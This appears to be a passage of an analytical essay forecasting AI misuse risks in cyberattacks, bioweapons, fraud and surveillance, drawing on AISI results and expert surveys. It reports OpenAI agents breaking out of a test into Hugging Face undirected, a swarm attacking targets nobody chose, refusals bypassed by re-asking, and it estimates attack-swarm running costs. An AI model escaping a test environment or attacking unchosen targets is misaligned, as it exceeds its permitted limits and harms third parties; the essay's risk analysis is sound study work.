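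Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months changes a forecast a great deal. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower rate gives 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years, while the faster rate gives 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two.

Progress outpaced even the faster curve. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, succeeding on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By December, progress had exceeded AISI's forecasts, which the institute had been revising upward all year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro. AISI then wrote that there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow, The Jakarta Post reports.

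AISI acknowledges weaknesses in the curve. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the task set can no longer measure the best models properly. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, which suggests the estimate is robust for the period before Mythos Preview. But AISI describes the curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

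The ability to complete longer tasks is also far from the ability to cause catastrophic harm. In a July 2026 report on the American power grid, listed in *Threat Modeling*, a collection of risk studies by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, or 700 million person-days without power compared with about 70,000 (for example, 280,000 people for six hours). The trend in task length doesn't show how much of that gap a better model would close.

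### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

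If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying this by the experts' probability that it happens at all gives about a 16% chance by then. But much of this risk is not misuse. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

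The answers vary even more with the assumed pace of AI progress, which none of the experts can check. They gave a 0.08% probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 1% probability, about twelve times as high, if it is rapid.

Another survey, by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks, as Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Even with practical mitigation, the experts put a 12% probability on AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe within five years, meaning more than a million deaths, losses over $100 billion or something comparable. This is more alarming than the other survey's 16%, which covered every kind of AI-driven event and set the threshold at 50 deaths. The surveys asked different people different questions, so neither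 figure refutes the other, but a reader who saw only one would be too confident in it.

### Cyberattacks and the botnet warning

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most specific recent forecast in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a lasting botnet that controlled the whole internet, at a cost that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge whether it was right.

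Amodei was writing about misalignment, specifically a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, with a similar tendency to attack targets nobody had chosen. His forecast also matters for misuse, because a state or gang that controlled such a swarm could do the same damage on purpose. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar date in October, warning that major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments do not improve their security.

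Security specialists quoted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagree about how realistic the botnet threat is. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea "far-fetched" and objects that Amodei does not show how it would get from concept to reality. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thinks swarms could already do billions of dollars in damage, since they would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers.

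Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objects that a swarm of agents needs models and computing power, while an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run. If the agents use a commercial model, the company that provides it can detect them and cut them off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model instead has to pay for the computing.

AISI's results allow a rough estimate of that cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, a swarm of 1,000 agents, about the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face, would cost some $260,000 a day. A state could afford this for months, and a successful ransomware gang could afford it for days. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of 100 million tokens on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight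 model, at $1.19. At that price, a thousand agents using tokens as fast as Astra did would cost about $1,400 a day. DeepSeek V4-Pro is far too weak for the job Amodei describes, so Lee's constraint holds for now, but it will weaken as cheap models improve.

A takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 therefore seems unlikely, but an attack by agents that does billions of dollars in damage is quite plausible. Amodei's forecast would be easier to judge if he had said how many machines the botnet would control and for how long. Smaller incidents are already happening. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

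### How long a guarded capability stays guarded

A developer can restrict its own model, but the restriction loses much of its value once someone else publishes an equally capable one. In mid-2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed models in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks. On simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the lag across all abilities at about 4 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer Epoch AI estimate by Barry, covers GLM-5.3.

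The doubling time converts months into ability. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of *L* months leaves the frontier ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/4.7):

| Lag | Frontier task length ÷ open-weight task length |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 2.8 |
| 10 months | 4.4 |

If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, then when the best guarded model can reliably do a task that takes an expert eight hours, the best open model can do one that takes about three to four and a half hours. That lead is small, but it may be larger at the moment because the strongest closed models have been ahead of the trend since April 2026. AISI warns that its comparison is not a prediction of whether open models will make the same jump.

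The first sign came in July 2026, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish three months earlier. Kimi K3 succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It also never gained full control of a target in 41 tests of exploit writing, while those models did so in 20 on average. An open model can thus complete an attack once long before it can do so reliably, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry against a victim who isn't watching.

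Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail frontier models by 4 to 7 months, one with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027. A stolen model or a widely shared jailbreak could give attackers that ability sooner.

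Defenders can do a good deal in that time, though not everything. Infosecurity Magazine lists recommendations from Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC. Within a week or two, a hospital could find out which of its systems are reachable from the internet and disconnect any that don't need to be. Within a few months, it could give its administrators passkeys, which, unlike passwords, phishing sites cannot steal, and check that it can restore its records from a backup. Haigh also wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, which for many would mean reorganising their IT departments. Replacing an old scanner that can no longer receive updates may take years of budgeting, so the hospital would have to take it offline and work around it. Developers can help by giving defenders the guarded model first, so they can search their own software for vulnerabilities.

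### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview showed how abruptly a model can become dangerous. The UK government gave more direct evidence in December 2025, when it reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The claim about laboratory work goes further than the results of the eight-week laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, which found no clear gain in completing the core tasks.

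*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), the most relevant survey, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Over ten years, those risks amount to a 3% and a 14% chance. Most of the experts did not expect such a model before 2030, but an OpenAI model had already reached that level on the relevant test in 2025.

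The experts badly underestimated how fast AI would advance, so by their own reasoning the higher risk already applies. But they made the 1.5% estimate before the laboratory trial, and might now expect a high score on a written test to add less risk. They also thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders, together with safeguards on the models, would bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4%.

Most developers use the same threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but there are reasons to expect the chemical risk to grow more slowly. A chemical agent does not spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and transport more of it. Better advice from a model does not reduce the quantity of ingredients the attacker has to buy.

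Developers seem to expect the least change in the risk from nuclear weapons. Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, but not for nuclear weapons. OpenAI keeps them only in its research category, because a weapon requires fissile material and classified knowledge. A radiological device is easier to make because it only scatters radioactive material. That simplicity also leaves less for an AI to help with, since the hard part is obtaining the material.

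### Fraud, persuasion and surveillance

Fraud has the best baseline data of any misuse category. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion recorded in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to forecast the losses the FBI would report in later years.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
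| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Many respondents expected deception to be the main driver, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. They estimated that rapid progress would add $24 billion in 2031.

In the median forecasts, losses grow more slowly than they have in recent years. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Another six years at that rate would bring them to about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid progress. The experts did give a one in four chance of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid. But the median forecasts look too low unless banks and police have become much better at stopping fraud.

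Company executives also expect growth, though their opinion is weaker evidence because they read the same news as everyone else. FM magazine's *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk* reports on a World Economic Forum survey in which AI and cyber-enabled fraud were among the three main trends executives expected to reshape cybersecurity in 2026. Regular data on how much fraud involves AI would help more, since Bengio and colleagues note that systematic evidence on its prevalence and severity is still limited.

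The 272 experts ranked false or misleading information among the five risks they expected to be most severe between 2025 and 2030. Models already persuade well in paid trials, but real influence operations mostly fail to find an audience, so growth in the misuse of models for persuasion depends on who has one. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei names AI companies as a risk, partly because some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. A company that wanted to shift its users' opinions, or a government that pressured it to do so, could reach them without first building an audience.

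Growth in surveillance may be the easiest to predict, because states already have the data and the motive, and today's models can read the messages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a system that analyses widely available information on a massive scale to infer the most intimate details of every citizen's life. Civil liberties law did not anticipate that ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Those who expected more backsliding cited surveillance, censorship and repression. But the question measures the form of government, and a country could watch its citizens far more closely while formally remaining a democracy.

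### Two forecasts that have come due

In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that extrapolating from the systems of the time suggested a substantial risk that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces for a biological attack. He warned that this could enable many more people to carry out a large attack.

It is fair to call his forecast half right. He was right about the direction of the models' knowledge and roughly right about the timing. By 2025 they were outscoring virologists on written tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would meaningfully help a novice. The evidence from the first two years goes against his claim about "all the missing pieces", since novices in the laboratory trial still lacked several of them. Nobody has published a comparable trial of models from the third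 year. The absence of an attack proves little either way, because he forecast an ability and attacks were already very rare. Anthropic's later judgement that its models may cross the threshold for known weapons supports him somewhat, but he runs the company.

In its May 2025 assessment of AI and the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. Anthropic's and Google's records of misuse support the first judgement, but they don't show how many attacks would have happened without AI. The agency also judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed.

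As far as anyone has reported, that second judgement has been right about criminals and spies, since people still chose the targets in even the most automated campaigns. But it was wrong about what AI could do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, and by December two models had taken over a hardened network by themselves. "Unlikely" in British intelligence assessments means a probability of about 25% to 35%, so the agency had allowed for the possibility that it was wrong. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which Haigh wrote after those results, takes a much more urgent view.

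The NCSC, AISI and the biology experts all expected models to gain new abilities later than they did. Amodei's forecast of abilities was closer, but the harm he feared from them has not appeared. These track records are a reason to expect new abilities sooner than forecast, but not to assume that harm will follow on the same schedule.

### The case that information is not the obstacle

Sceptics explain that pattern by arguing that lack of information was never the main thing holding attackers back, so AI that supplies more of it changes little. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from history that weapons programmes depended on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working alongside others, and on organisations that could keep a team together. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work. It sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo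 building in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it had used a strain meant for vaccines. Its sarin attack on the city's underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than its leaders wanted.

The laboratory trial fits this account, because participants who used AI still spoiled their work and rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model. Getting materials is also an obstacle, which is why the surveyed experts thought DNA screening would remove so much of the risk. Lack of motive may be the greatest obstacle. Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and those who do have usually chosen guns, bombs or vehicles.

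But AI can supply missing skill. Agents can already hack simulated networks, and hacking requires hardly any materials. Ransomware gangs also clearly have a motive. The sceptics' argument therefore gives little reason to worry less about cybercrime or fraud, and no reason to worry less about surveillance by a state that already has the staff, the data and the will to carry it out.

In biology their argument is still strong, though Aum supports it less than it first appears. The cult lacked the knowledge to tell a vaccine strain from a dangerous one, and a competent adviser might have pointed out the mistake. The argument from motive also assumes that no more people would try if success became easier. Some of those who chose a gun may have done so because they thought anything more ambitious would fail.
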